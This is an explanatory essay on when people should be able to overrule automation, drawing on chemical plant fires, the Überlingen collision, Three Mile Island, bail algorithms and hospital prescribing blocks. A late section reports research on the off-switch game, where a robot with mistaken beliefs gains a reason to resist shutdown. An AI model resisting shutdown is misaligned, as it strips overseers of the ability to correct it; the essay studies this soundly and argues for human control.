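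The CSB attributes the severity of the fire partly to the lack of gas detectors and partly to the lack of remote valves. A detector alone might have alerted someone to the leak before it ignited, but that person would have had to enter the vapour to close the tank by hand, as the workers at KMCO did. If the tank had been fitted only with a remote valve, the fire would have been the first warning, and the valve would then have had to work without power.

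The CSB therefore recommended valves that "fail closed", which shut when they lose power. Some have a link that melts in a fire and releases a spring to shut the valve. By the time of the 2023 report, the company had installed 98 emergency shutdown valves of this kind. The CSB's *Board Action Report* (2026) reports that the company has since finished installing gas detectors in all its storage and transfer areas where leaks could occur.

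### Philadelphia: the acid and the hydrocarbons

On 21 June 2019, a corroded pipe elbow burst at the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery, in a unit that used hydrofluoric acid to make a petrol ingredient. The acid is highly toxic and turns to vapour when it escapes. Here the control room had plenty of warnings, and the CSB's *Fire and Explosions at Philadelphia Energy Solutions Refinery Hydrofluoric Acid Alkylation Unit* (2022) gives the timing of the response almost to the second.

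| Time (a.m.) | Since the rupture | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 4:00:16 | 0 | Elbow bursts, and the first alarms follow within seconds |
| 4:02:06 | 1 min 50 s | Vapour ignites and the control room's camera pictures go black |
| 4:02:37 | 2 min 21 s | Operator starts the acid drain |
| 4:12 | About 12 min | Operator tries to start the water pumps, which do not respond |
| 4:22 | About 22 min | Vessel V-1 bursts in the largest of three explosions |
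| 4:39 | About 39 min | Shift supervisor starts a water pump by hand |

The operator first saw alarms for vibration and low flow, then many others in quick succession, including some from acid detectors. The operator thought a pump had lost flow. A colleague at the unit replied by radio that it was something bigger, but the message was garbled. After the ignition, another colleague told the operator to drain the acid and shut everything down.

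From the control room, operators drained about 339,000 pounds (154 tonnes) of acid into a separate drum, but they could not cut off the hydrocarbons. The unit had emergency valves on the inlets of the pumps next to the burst elbow, but none between those pumps and the two large columns beyond them. Hydrocarbons from the columns fed a jet of flame that heated the underside of V-1 until the steel gave way. A 17-tonne fragment flew across the Schuylkill River. About 676,000 pounds (307 tonnes) of hydrocarbons escaped, and most burned.

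Only 5,239 pounds (2.4 tonnes) of acid escaped, but the drain doesn't fully explain why the release was so small. The escaped acid came from failed pipes and equipment that contained it in low concentration, whereas the drain emptied the main acid vessel and the equipment around it. This lowered the risk of a far larger release. In 1987, a refinery in Texas City released between 30,000 and 53,000 pounds of the same acid, and more than 1,000 residents went to hospital. The Philadelphia drain moved at least six times as much acid as the Texas City refinery released.

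The timing suggests that this precaution mattered. If the drain emptied the acid within eight minutes, as designed, it finished by about 4:11, some eleven minutes before V-1 burst 140 feet from the acid vessel. Flying debris could still have hit the drum, which was 200 feet from V-1.

A remote valve for the hydrocarbons would have made the fire less severe but probably not prevented it. An operator who closed the valve when starting the drain would have been 31 seconds too late to prevent the ignition. But V-1 withstood the flames for another 20 minutes. The CSB concluded in 2022 that isolating the hydrocarbons could have prevented the explosions, and in the 2024 study it wrote that isolation would have prevented them. The 2022 wording is better supported, because nobody knows how long the liquid left in the pipes would have kept the flame burning.

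Remote controls can fail just when people need them, as happened with the water cannons meant to wash acid out of the air. The unit lost communication with the cannons' pumps at the moment of ignition, and its backup power failed nine seconds later. A field operator tried to reach the pumps but had to turn back because of the heat. The supervisor, wearing protective clothing, started one almost 40 minutes after the leak began.

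The fire was out by about 8:30 the next morning. It caused an estimated $750 million in property damage, and five workers and a firefighter had minor injuries. Five days later, the company announced that it would close the refinery. It had been through bankruptcy the year before, so the fire may not have been the only reason.

### How far the accidents support remote valves

The CSB chose the six accidents because they escalated without remote isolation. Like aviation crash investigations, this sample leaves out cases in which people intervened successfully, so it doesn't show how often a working valve limits the damage.

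Insurers had recommended remote isolation valves to two of the companies before their accidents, to KMCO in 2010 and to the TPC Group in 2016. Explosions at TPC's Texas plant in November 2019 cost about $600 million, including damage to nearby homes and businesses. The CSB applied a decision chart published in 2003 by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, and found that under its criteria, all six cases called for remote isolation. The chart cannot be used to estimate how much loss each valve would have prevented, and the safety engineer Trevor Kletz pointed out in 1975 that fitting one to everything that might leak would be impractical.

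The CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), which writes standards for the oil industry, to turn its advice on remote valves into requirements. It also asked two federal agencies to make companies assess whether they need such valves. *Board Action Report* (Messer, 2026) records that API revised its standard on refinery valves in May 2026. The revision changed "should" to "shall" in several clauses and added requirements for tanks that store flammable liquids. The CSB accepted the changes in July 2026 and closed its recommendation to API.

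### Stops that cause accidents

The CSB quotes an API warning that an automatic valve shutting at the wrong time can cause excessive pressure. A badly timed closure can also stop workers from moving liquid out of a threatened tank. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety, automatic valves act faster and remove the chance of operator error, while operator-activated valves avoid false trips. Operators can also shut down a safeguard that is working correctly, as they did with emergency cooling at Three Mile Island in 1979.

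Machine builders face a similar problem with stop buttons. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop:

- **Category 0** cuts power to the moving parts immediately.
- **Category 1** uses power to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts it.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

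An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 2 suits ordinary pauses, such as a robot arm holding its position while someone loads a part.

Cutting power at once, called a category 0 stop, is safest when the machine then stops quickly and stays still. A heavy grinding wheel might stop in two seconds under its electric brake but coast for a minute without power, perhaps with someone's sleeve caught in it. A magnet crane that loses power drops its load. In a chemical reactor that generates heat, cutting power to the cooling pump and the stirrer can start the runaway reaction that the operator wanted to prevent.

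Process engineers decide separately for each valve what it should do when power fails. A valve that could feed fuel to a fire should usually close, and one that supplies cooling water should usually open. The motor-driven valves at Deer Park stayed in position when they lost power. This design avoids an accidental shutdown during a brief power cut, but it left the tank valves open during the fire.

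### How engineers give credit to a person

Many companies use layer of protection analysis to decide in advance how far to rely on an operator. The analyst estimates how often the first cause of one accident scenario occurs, then multiplies this by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed. When the safeguard is an operator's response to an alarm, analysts usually set this probability at 0.1, in line with the factor of 10 that the HSE allows.

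The operator earns this credit only if the alarm is clear, the response is simple and practised, and there is enough time to act. A common minimum is ten minutes, and some companies require 20 or more. The alarm must also be independent of the original fault. For example, if a broken level gauge causes a tank to overflow, the operator earns no credit for responding to an alarm that relies on the same gauge.

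Suppose a pump seal fails once in ten years, and one such leak in ten would cause a major fire if nobody acted:

0.1 failures a year × 0.1 = 0.01 major fires a year, or one in 100 years

If a gas alarm gives an operator enough time to close a remote valve, the figure becomes

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 major fires a year, or one in 1,000 years

A company that accepts only one such fire in 10,000 years still has to reduce the risk by another factor of ten. An independent automatic shut-off that fails no more than one time in ten would be enough. A second alarm for the same operator would not be, because an operator who is away from the desk misses both alarms.

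At Deer Park, the leak lasted long enough before ignition to meet a ten-minute minimum for crediting the operator's response, but there was no alarm, so the operator's failure probability was effectively 1. In Philadelphia, the alarms came within seconds, but the vapour ignited in under two minutes, so an analyst should not credit the operator with preventing the fire. The 20 minutes before V-1 burst would have been enough to credit the operator with preventing that explosion if there had been a valve to close.

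Like Srivastava and Sah's equation, this calculation normally leaves the size of the accident fixed. If the operator closes the valve after ignition, nine out of ten major fires become smaller ones, but they still happen. To get the full expected loss, an analyst has to add these smaller fires as a separate scenario.

### How much control the software has

The US military standard *MIL-STD-882E* classifies software by how much control it has over hazardous equipment and what can intervene if it fails.

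| Category | Name | Role of the software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no possibility of safe intervention to prevent an accident |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment but leaves time for independent safeguards to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately |
| 3 | Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that another system or a person must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent backups in either case |
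| 4 | Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator acting |
| 5 | No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and provides no safety information |

A program that only displays an alarm can still fall into category 2 if an operator relies on it to learn of a leak and must respond immediately, because its failure can allow an accident.

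*Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) explains that software with a lower category number has more autonomy and takes more effort to assure. The standard uses the category and the severity of the possible accident to set how thoroughly engineers must check the software. For the worst accidents, categories 1 and 2 both require the most thorough checking. For accidents one level less severe, engineers no longer have to analyse the code itself if the software moves from category 1 to category 2. A safeguard that exists only on paper could therefore lead to weaker checks, much as Boeing's assumption that pilots would react quickly helped justify a single sensor for MCAS.

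The category affects how likely a software fault is, because more thorough checks find more faults, but not how much damage a fault does. Pipe inspections and pump monitoring likewise make leaks rarer. An operator who responds to an alarm before anything escapes lowers the likelihood of an accident, and layer of protection analysis counts this. In Philadelphia, the leak had already begun, so the acid drain and the water cannons could only reduce the severity.

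### Advice on AI in industrial control

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published advice on using AI in operational technology, the computer systems that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), co-written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warns that models of an industrial process can drift over time and that AI can lead to safety processes being bypassed. According to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, the advice's final section stresses keeping people involved in decisions, building in failsafe mechanisms and detecting anomalies.

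Deer Park shows why a person in the control room also needs a system that detects unusual changes and valves that close by themselves. The outlet pressure began rising two hours before the seal failed, but it stayed within the alarm limits. A detection system might have flagged the rise, though someone would still have had to recognise a failing seal from a change of 4 psi. Once the fire had cut the power, only a valve that closed by itself could have isolated the tank.

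## When people overruled automation that was right: Überlingen, Three Mile Island and bail judges

On the 737 MAX, crews had to overrule MCAS because it was acting on a false reading. But people who can overrule faulty automation can also overrule automation that is working correctly, and doing so can cause as much damage as a machine's own failure. Wrongful overrides contributed to the mid-air collision at Überlingen that killed 71 people in 2002 and to the melting of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in 1979. These accidents show how bad a wrongful override can be, but not how common such overrides are. Bail courts offer better evidence of how common they are, because judges there accept or reject an algorithm's advice in thousands of similar cases.

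### Überlingen, second by second

TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, is the last protection against a collision when air traffic controllers have failed to keep two aircraft apart. It picks up signals from nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each will come closest. It first issues a warning, then a command to climb or descend if the danger continues. The units on the two aircraft coordinate by radio, so one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The pilots fly the manoeuvre by hand, and the system's calculations allow them five seconds to start.

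On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were converging at right angles near Überlingen in southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. The timings below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS traffic warning | TCAS traffic warning |
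| 43 | Controller starts to order a fast descent to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | Pilot begins to descend, and TCAS commands a climb | TCAS commands a descent |
| 34 | | Captain disconnects the autopilot and descends |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order, and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | TCAS commands a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew radios that it is making a TCAS descent |
| 8 | TCAS commands a faster climb | |
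| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no duties on this flight and sat behind the commander, said that TCAS was commanding a climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then reported traffic at 36,000 feet, when the Tupolev was already below that height, so climbing would have seemed to take the crew towards the other aircraft. He also told them the Boeing was to their right, when it was to their left.

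Either set of instructions would have worked alone, but the aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. A simulation by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first TCAS commands. Each would have moved about 700 feet in opposite directions in the half minute left. The BFU also considered that the controller's order would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below its original height when the paths crossed, and without TCAS the Boeing would have been well above it.

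The Tupolev crew could not see the command TCAS had given the Boeing. To judge whether to override their own, they needed to know that the Boeing was probably receiving the opposite instruction and that its crew would probably obey it. Russia argued in a dissenting statement that the Boeing crew could have avoided the collision, since they were on the same frequency and could hear the controller ordering the Tupolev down. That is true in principle, but the Boeing crew would also have had to overrule TCAS, based on a guess about what the Tupolev crew would do next.

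The Tupolev's flight manual gave conflicting guidance on whether to follow the controller or TCAS. It described following the controller's instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision and called TCAS an additional instrument, but elsewhere it prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS command. The crew had passed a course on TCAS but had never practised with it in a simulator, and Russia did not require the system on domestic flights.

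The controller in Zurich was in a poor position to overrule anyone. He was working alone at two screens while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. The main telephone lines and the visual alarm for aircraft on converging paths were off for maintenance. An alarm alerted a controller in Karlsruhe 128 seconds before the collision, but he could not reach Zurich by phone. According to the BFU, Zurich had to order the descent at least 103 seconds before the collision to keep the normal 1,000 feet between the aircraft, so a working telephone would have left about 25 seconds to pass on the warning. After giving his order, the Zurich controller had to rely on a radar picture that updated only every 12 seconds, and he did not hear the Boeing crew's report because another pilot was calling him.

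TCAS could reverse its commands if a crew did the opposite of them, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. At Überlingen the two aircraft descended almost together, so the commands did not reverse. Engineers had already developed a software change to fix this. According to Eurocontrol's simulation, it would have reversed the commands in time, provided that the Boeing crew responded. TCAS version 7.1, which European rules have required on existing airliners since December 2015, includes a later form of that change.

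### The same conflict over Japan

Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines flights had nearly collided in the same way. On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller cleared flight 907, a Boeing 747, to climb across the path of flight 958, a DC-10. At 15:54 he noticed the conflict but, according to the Aviation Safety Network, ordered the wrong aircraft to descend. TCAS then commanded the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller's order and kept descending, while the DC-10's captain followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

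The 747 and the DC-10 missed each other. Fullbrook (2002) put the gap at 10 metres, but the investigators estimated 20 to 60 metres vertically and over 100 metres horizontally. Fullbrook credits the DC-10's pilot with preventing the collision, whereas the summary *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001* credits the 747's crew. The last-moment manoeuvre threw people about the 747's cabin, and The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) counted 88 passengers and 12 crew among the injured. Jeziorski reported 676 people on the two aircraft.

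In both cases a crew disobeyed a correct TCAS command because a controller had told them to do the opposite. Everyone aboard died at Überlingen, but nobody died in the Japanese case. Daylight probably made the difference, because pilots who can see that their first override was a mistake can still avoid a collision with a late second one. The Japanese aircraft met in mid-afternoon, whereas the BFU found that the crews over Überlingen could not judge each other's height or flight path in the dark until it was too late. Both Überlingen crews reacted in the last seconds, but the Tupolev's pilot pulled back too late to stop its descent, and the Boeing's captain pushed his aircraft further down.

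### A narrower right to refuse

Before the collision, International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) procedures left pilots free to use "their best judgement and full authority" in resolving a traffic conflict. The BFU argued that this freedom defeated the purpose of TCAS, since the pilot has no better basis for the decision than the system does. Japan's investigators reached a similar conclusion about their country's near miss and asked ICAO to give TCAS priority over controllers. They published their report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

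The BFU made the same request that October. ICAO has since adopted this order of priority, as the pilots' website Code7700 notes in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*. Pilots must follow a TCAS command even when a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

Pilots can therefore still override TCAS, but with two limits. They need a specific reason to refuse a command, and the BFU recommended that even then they should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The second limit matters because the other crew is probably manoeuvring too. If one crew stays level while the other descends, the distance between them still grows, though more slowly than if both had followed TCAS, but if both descend, it may not grow at all.

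### Three Mile Island: too much water on the gauge

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The valve should have closed again, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape. A light in the control room showed only whether the control system was powering the device that held the valve open. When the light went out, the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

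According to the 1979 report of the presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny, falling pressure automatically started the emergency pumps about two minutes into the Three Mile Island accident. The pumps injected roughly 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute, but within another two and a half minutes the operators had shut off one pump and cut the flow from the other to below 100 gallons a minute.

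They were responding to a gauge on the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor that normally holds water with a cushion of steam above it to keep the pressure steady. Operators had learned never to let the tank fill completely. The gauge showed the level rising, so they concluded that the emergency pumps were adding too much water. But the falling pressure had let water boil elsewhere in the system, and the steam was pushing water into the pressuriser and out through the open valve. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor itself. Other clues included the low pressure and a hot pipe beyond the relief valve, but the valve had been leaking before the accident and the operators were used to high temperature readings there.

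The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until someone closed a backup valve in the same line. By then the system had lost more than 32,000 gallons, over a third of its water. The loss averaged about 225 gallons a minute, which the emergency pumps could have replaced several times over at full flow, but not at the reduced flow. The main coolant pumps kept a mixture of water and steam moving through the core for a while, but they were vibrating, and the operators had turned off the last of them by about 100 minutes into the accident. The water around the top of the core then boiled away.

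About half the core melted, and close to 20 tonnes of it flowed to the bottom of the reactor vessel, which held. The clean-up took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates that the two million people living nearby received, on average, less radiation than they would from a chest X-ray. The Kemeny Commission concluded that if the operators had left the emergency cooling on in the early stages of the accident, it would have been a minor incident.

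An almost identical override had done no damage 18 months earlier. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators also cut back the emergency water when they saw the pressuriser level rise. But the reactor was at only 9% power, so the core gave off much less heat after shutdown, and they found and closed off the open valve after about 20 minutes. One of the manufacturer's engineers warned colleagues that the same action at a higher power could damage the fuel. The company did not pass on his advice to its customers before the Three Mile Island accident.

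The two plants show why the harm from a wrongful override depends on time as much as the harm from a machine's failure. The operators at Three Mile Island could probably have saved most of the core by restoring the full flow at any point in the first hour and a half, but they had no reason to do so while they believed the gauge.

Shortly after the accident, the NRC told operators of this type of reactor to keep the emergency pumps running until measurements met set conditions. One was that the water be at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point at the current pressure. A full pressuriser was no longer enough reason to turn the pumps off. Like the rule on TCAS, this still let people intervene but specified the evidence they needed first.

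### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

When US police arrest someone, a judge often decides whether to release the person until trial. In many courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime, and recommends release or detention. The judge makes the final decision. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang asked whether judges improve decisions by overruling the recommendation.

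A direct comparison of judges with the algorithm fails because outcomes are known only for people who were released. If a judge releases someone against the algorithm's advice, the record later shows whether that person misbehaved. But if the judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out what that person would have done, so the record doesn't reveal when a judge has detained someone harmless.

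Courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and the researchers used this to fill the gap. Each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, so lenient judges release some defendants similar to those strict judges detain. The researchers compared outcomes under stricter and more lenient judges to estimate how often the detained defendants would have misbehaved. They could then compare each judge's decisions with what the algorithm would have achieved.

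They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. The researchers found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to striking recent events.

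These figures are shares of judges, not of overrides, so they don't mean that nine out of ten overrides were mistakes. The study also measures judges by defendants' misconduct before trial, but a judge who releases a single parent despite a high risk score may know the risk and think detention would do more harm.

*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge saw a risk assessment. Seeing it did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and decisions based on the assessment alone would generally have been worse than the judge's. This isn't a direct replication, because the algorithm, the decision and the method all differ from the earlier study's, but it does mean that the 90% figure should not be applied to every court.

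The closest parallel to the bail result comes from hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could choose a lower-scoring applicant over a higher-scoring one, and those who did so more often hired people who left sooner. This suggests that many of their exceptions reflected bias or misjudgement rather than better information.

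### When the power to overrule is worth having

Whether override authority reduces harm overall depends on how often people use it rightly and wrongly, and on what is at stake each time. The net value per decision is

net value = p·c·L − (1−p)·w·M

Here p is the chance that the machine is wrong. If it is wrong, the person overrules it with probability c and avoids a loss of L. If it is right, the person overrules it with probability w and causes a loss of M.

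Suppose a machine is wrong in 1% of decisions, and its supervisor catches 70% of the errors but also overrules 5% of the correct decisions. Each caught error prevents 100 units of harm, and each wrongful override causes 20. In 10,000 decisions, the supervisor catches 70 of the 100 errors, which prevents 7,000 units of harm, but overrules 495 of the 9,900 correct decisions, which causes 9,900. Letting the supervisor override the machine therefore adds 2,900 units of harm, or 0.29 per decision. If each wrongful override caused only 10 units, it would instead reduce harm by about 0.21 units per decision.

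The supervisor wrongly overrides only 5% of the machine's correct decisions, but because the machine is right 99 times as often as it is wrong, that produces seven wrongful overrides for every justified one. If each wrongful override costs 20, the supervisor would break even by cutting the rate to about 3.5%. Catching more errors would help much less, since the supervisor would have to catch 99% of them to break even.

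The authority to overrule a machine is less useful when the machine is more reliable. With M at 20 and the supervisor's abilities unchanged, the authority is worth having only if the machine errs more than once in 71 decisions. If a wrongful override does as much harm as a justified one prevents, as may be true in aviation or at a reactor, overrides do more good than harm only if the supervisor in the example overrules less than about 0.7% of correct decisions.

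A general reluctance to intervene shrinks the loss from overrides but doesn't turn it into a gain. If the supervisor becomes half as likely to overrule the machine in every case, c and w both halve, and so does the loss. The supervisor can turn the loss into a gain by getting better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The rule on TCAS and the NRC's conditions for stopping emergency pumps are meant to help with this by specifying which evidence justifies an override. The ban on manoeuvring against a TCAS command also lowers M. The best judges in the bail study were probably better at telling right outputs from wrong ones because they knew relevant facts that the algorithm lacked.

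The formula's accuracy depends on the estimate of L, which is uncertain because disasters are rare. If a caught error saves 1,000 on average instead of 100, the first example changes from a loss of 0.29 to a gain of about 6. Someone who removes an override because it has mostly caused trouble so far may not yet have seen the failure that would justify keeping it. Designers can also badly underestimate both p and L, as the two 737 MAX crashes showed.

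### The off-switch game

A similar calculation appears in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), a theoretical paper on AI safety in which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell asked when a robot would have a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, but is uncertain of U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the person decide.

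If the robot doesn't ask, its best choice is to act when the expected value of U is positive and otherwise to switch itself off. That is worth max(E[U], 0). A perfect judge would allow every good action and stop every bad one, which is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The value of deferring to that judge is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The value of deferring to a perfect judge can never be negative. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 50. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. A perfect judge would always prevent the loss, which raises the average to 0.9 × 10 = 9, so deferring is worth 5 more than acting at once.

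Now let the judge make mistakes, stopping a bad action with probability c and a good one with probability w. Deferring is then worth 9(1−w) − 5(1−c), which exceeds the 4 from acting at once by

5c − 9w

This is the net-value formula with p = 0.1, L = 50 and M = 10. A perfect judge has c = 1 and w = 0, which gives 5 as before. A judge who stops 70% of bad actions and 5% of good ones still adds about 3. If the same judge stopped 40% of good actions, the value would fall to −0.1, and the robot would do better by ignoring the switch. The two formulas match only when the robot would otherwise act. If the expected value of U were negative, the robot would otherwise switch itself off, and the judge would add value by allowing good actions.

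Wrongful overrides also do less harm in the game than they did in the accidents. Switching off the robot is always safe, so a mistaken stop loses only the benefit of the action. At Three Mile Island, the reactor was not safe without emergency cooling, so M included the melted core as well as the lost benefit of the cooling water.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot should remain uncertain about what people want. A robot that is sure of U gains nothing by asking a perfect judge and can lose by asking a fallible one. This approach has a weakness, because the robot's uncertainty may itself be wrong. Suppose the robot in the example estimates that 1% of its actions are bad, when the true figure is 10%. With a judge who stops 70% of bad actions and 5% of good ones, it would calculate that deferring is worth about −0.15, when the true value is about 3. It would then have a reason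 to resist the switch in the situation where people need it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) gives examples in which errors in a robot's starting beliefs lead it to ignore a command to shut down. This risk is a strong reason to have someone other than the machine decide whether an override stays in place.

Even a perfectly rational person can make the wrong decision about overruling a machine if the machine has information that the person lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024) shows that a machine may then have a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it has the same goal as the person. The operators at Three Mile Island also lacked important information, because they had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor. The NRC later required plants to install instruments that warn of inadequate core cooling, which makes the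 operators' authority more useful without reducing it.

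## Hospital prescribing: warnings doctors can dismiss and blocks they cannot

After the accidents at Überlingen and Three Mile Island, regulators restricted when people could overrule automation, but pilots and reactor operators could still physically do it. Hospital prescribing software can make overrides impossible. When an order looks dangerous, the software can show a warning that the doctor can dismiss, or it can refuse the order. Refusing the order prevents mistaken overrides as well as those that patients need.

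### How an order triggers an alert

Doctors in many hospitals enter prescriptions through computerised physician order entry (CPOE). The software checks each order against the patient's record and a database of rules, which may cover drugs that interact badly, recorded allergies, excessive doses, or drugs that are unsafe for someone with weak kidneys. If the order breaks a rule, a window opens. Davis (2005), in *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems*, lists the doctor's options as going ahead, changing the order, cancelling it or ordering laboratory tests.

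How easily a doctor can go ahead with an order despite a warning depends on the system's design. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, distinguishes a soft stop, which only issues a warning, from a hard stop, which blocks the order. A "nearly hard stop" falls between the two. Clinicians can get past it only by confirming, through a deliberately awkward procedure, that the patient needs the drugs.

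Many alerts are wrong because the record is incomplete or out of date. For example, if a patient has a recorded allergy to a tablet that combines oxycodone with paracetamol, the software warns against paracetamol alone, although the oxycodone may have caused the reaction. If a doctor switches a patient from one blood thinner to another, the software may warn about the combination because it still treats the old drug as active.

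Doctors dismiss most alerts in some settings. In six intensive care units in Boston, they overrode 88.5% of about 24,000 alerts. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, found that primary care providers accepted 40% of a similar number of drug-interaction alerts. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78% of 4,120 kidney-related alerts. Those who had received more than 20 of these alerts overrode 90.5%, while those who had received fewer overrode an average of 70%. This fits the common complaint of "alert fatigue", although the prescribers with the most alerts may also have received more alerts that were irrelevant.

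Doctors who often override alerts may be right to do so. When reviewers checked samples of these overrides against patients' records, they judged 82% appropriate in intensive care and 68% in primary care, but only 29% for the kidney alerts. The case for a hard stop is therefore much stronger for some alerts than for others.

### The Philadelphia trial

Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a nearly hard stop at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. The alert covered the combination of warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic, which together raise the risk of bleeding. Strom told Penn Medicine that this was one of the very few drug interactions "that have been shown to matter", so the alert had a better medical basis than most.

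The researchers randomly assigned half of 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them resident doctors, to the new alert. If one of these clinicians ordered either drug for a patient on the other, or both at once, they saw a message that the software could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, they could get round this only by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia or by phoning the pharmacist. Clinicians in the control group could place the order, and a pharmacist phoned to warn them.

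The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the group with the block and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. The block clearly changed what clinicians prescribed, but the measure may understate how well the pharmacists' calls worked, because ten minutes is a short time for a pharmacist to see an order and phone about it.

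It also delayed or prevented needed treatment for four patients. *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams* (2010), a medical blog post, gives details from the full paper. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, although infectious disease specialists had recommended it, and another never got it. Two others got warfarin late, by one day and three days. The trial's measure would have counted each of these cases as a success because nobody reordered the drug within ten minutes.

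The hospitals' ethics board ended the trial after six of its planned seven months. The board had originally been so confident in the block that it thought leaving the control group with only the pharmacists' calls was unethical, and it allowed the trial on condition that someone monitored the patients.

Strom thought the clinicians had probably been distracted partway through and never made the call, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. A patient who needs the drug remains at risk while the order is blocked, because the infection or the risk of a clot continues. The block stopped the prescription but left a busy clinician to restart the process. When a pharmacist phones instead, the order stands while the pharmacist and clinician discuss it. The hospitals kept the pharmacists' calls after the trial.

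It is harder to say whether the block did more harm than good. At the control group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders, but they dropped 111, or about 85 more. If the four delays were among those 85, the block avoided about 20 risky combinations for each patient whose treatment it delayed. David Bates, who wrote an editorial on the trial, considered missing the antibiotic riskier for the patients who needed it than the interaction would have been. That doesn't settle the question, because a delay would have to do about 20 times as much harm as a risky combination to cancel the benefit.

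The trial did not evaluate patients' outcomes, so it could not settle the question either. Penn Medicine reported that the delays harmed none of the four patients, but HealthExec quoted Strom as saying that the intervention "later caused harm".

Other research on prescribing alerts is more favourable. Almost all of the 69 studies reviewed in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reported better prescribing, and most of those that followed patients also reported better outcomes. The review notes two exceptions, the Philadelphia trial and a study in which surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

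Softer measures can also fail. In another randomised trial, an alert that clinicians had to respond to before continuing reduced joint prescriptions of warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers no more than a passive warning did. Strom advised reserving hard stops for cases where there is no alternative, such as when a doctor prescribes a pregnant woman isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects.

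### Harm after doctors dismiss a warning

Wong and colleagues (2018) instead studied alerts that doctors could dismiss. They examined 2,448 overridden alerts in the six Boston intensive care units between July 2016 and April 2017. Two pharmacists independently assessed each override, using criteria such as whether the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction, and judged 81.6% appropriate.

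Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the overrides. Reviewers who did not know the pharmacists' verdicts then found 56 adverse drug events, meaning injuries from the drug. The study reports 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, gives the rates for each type of alert.

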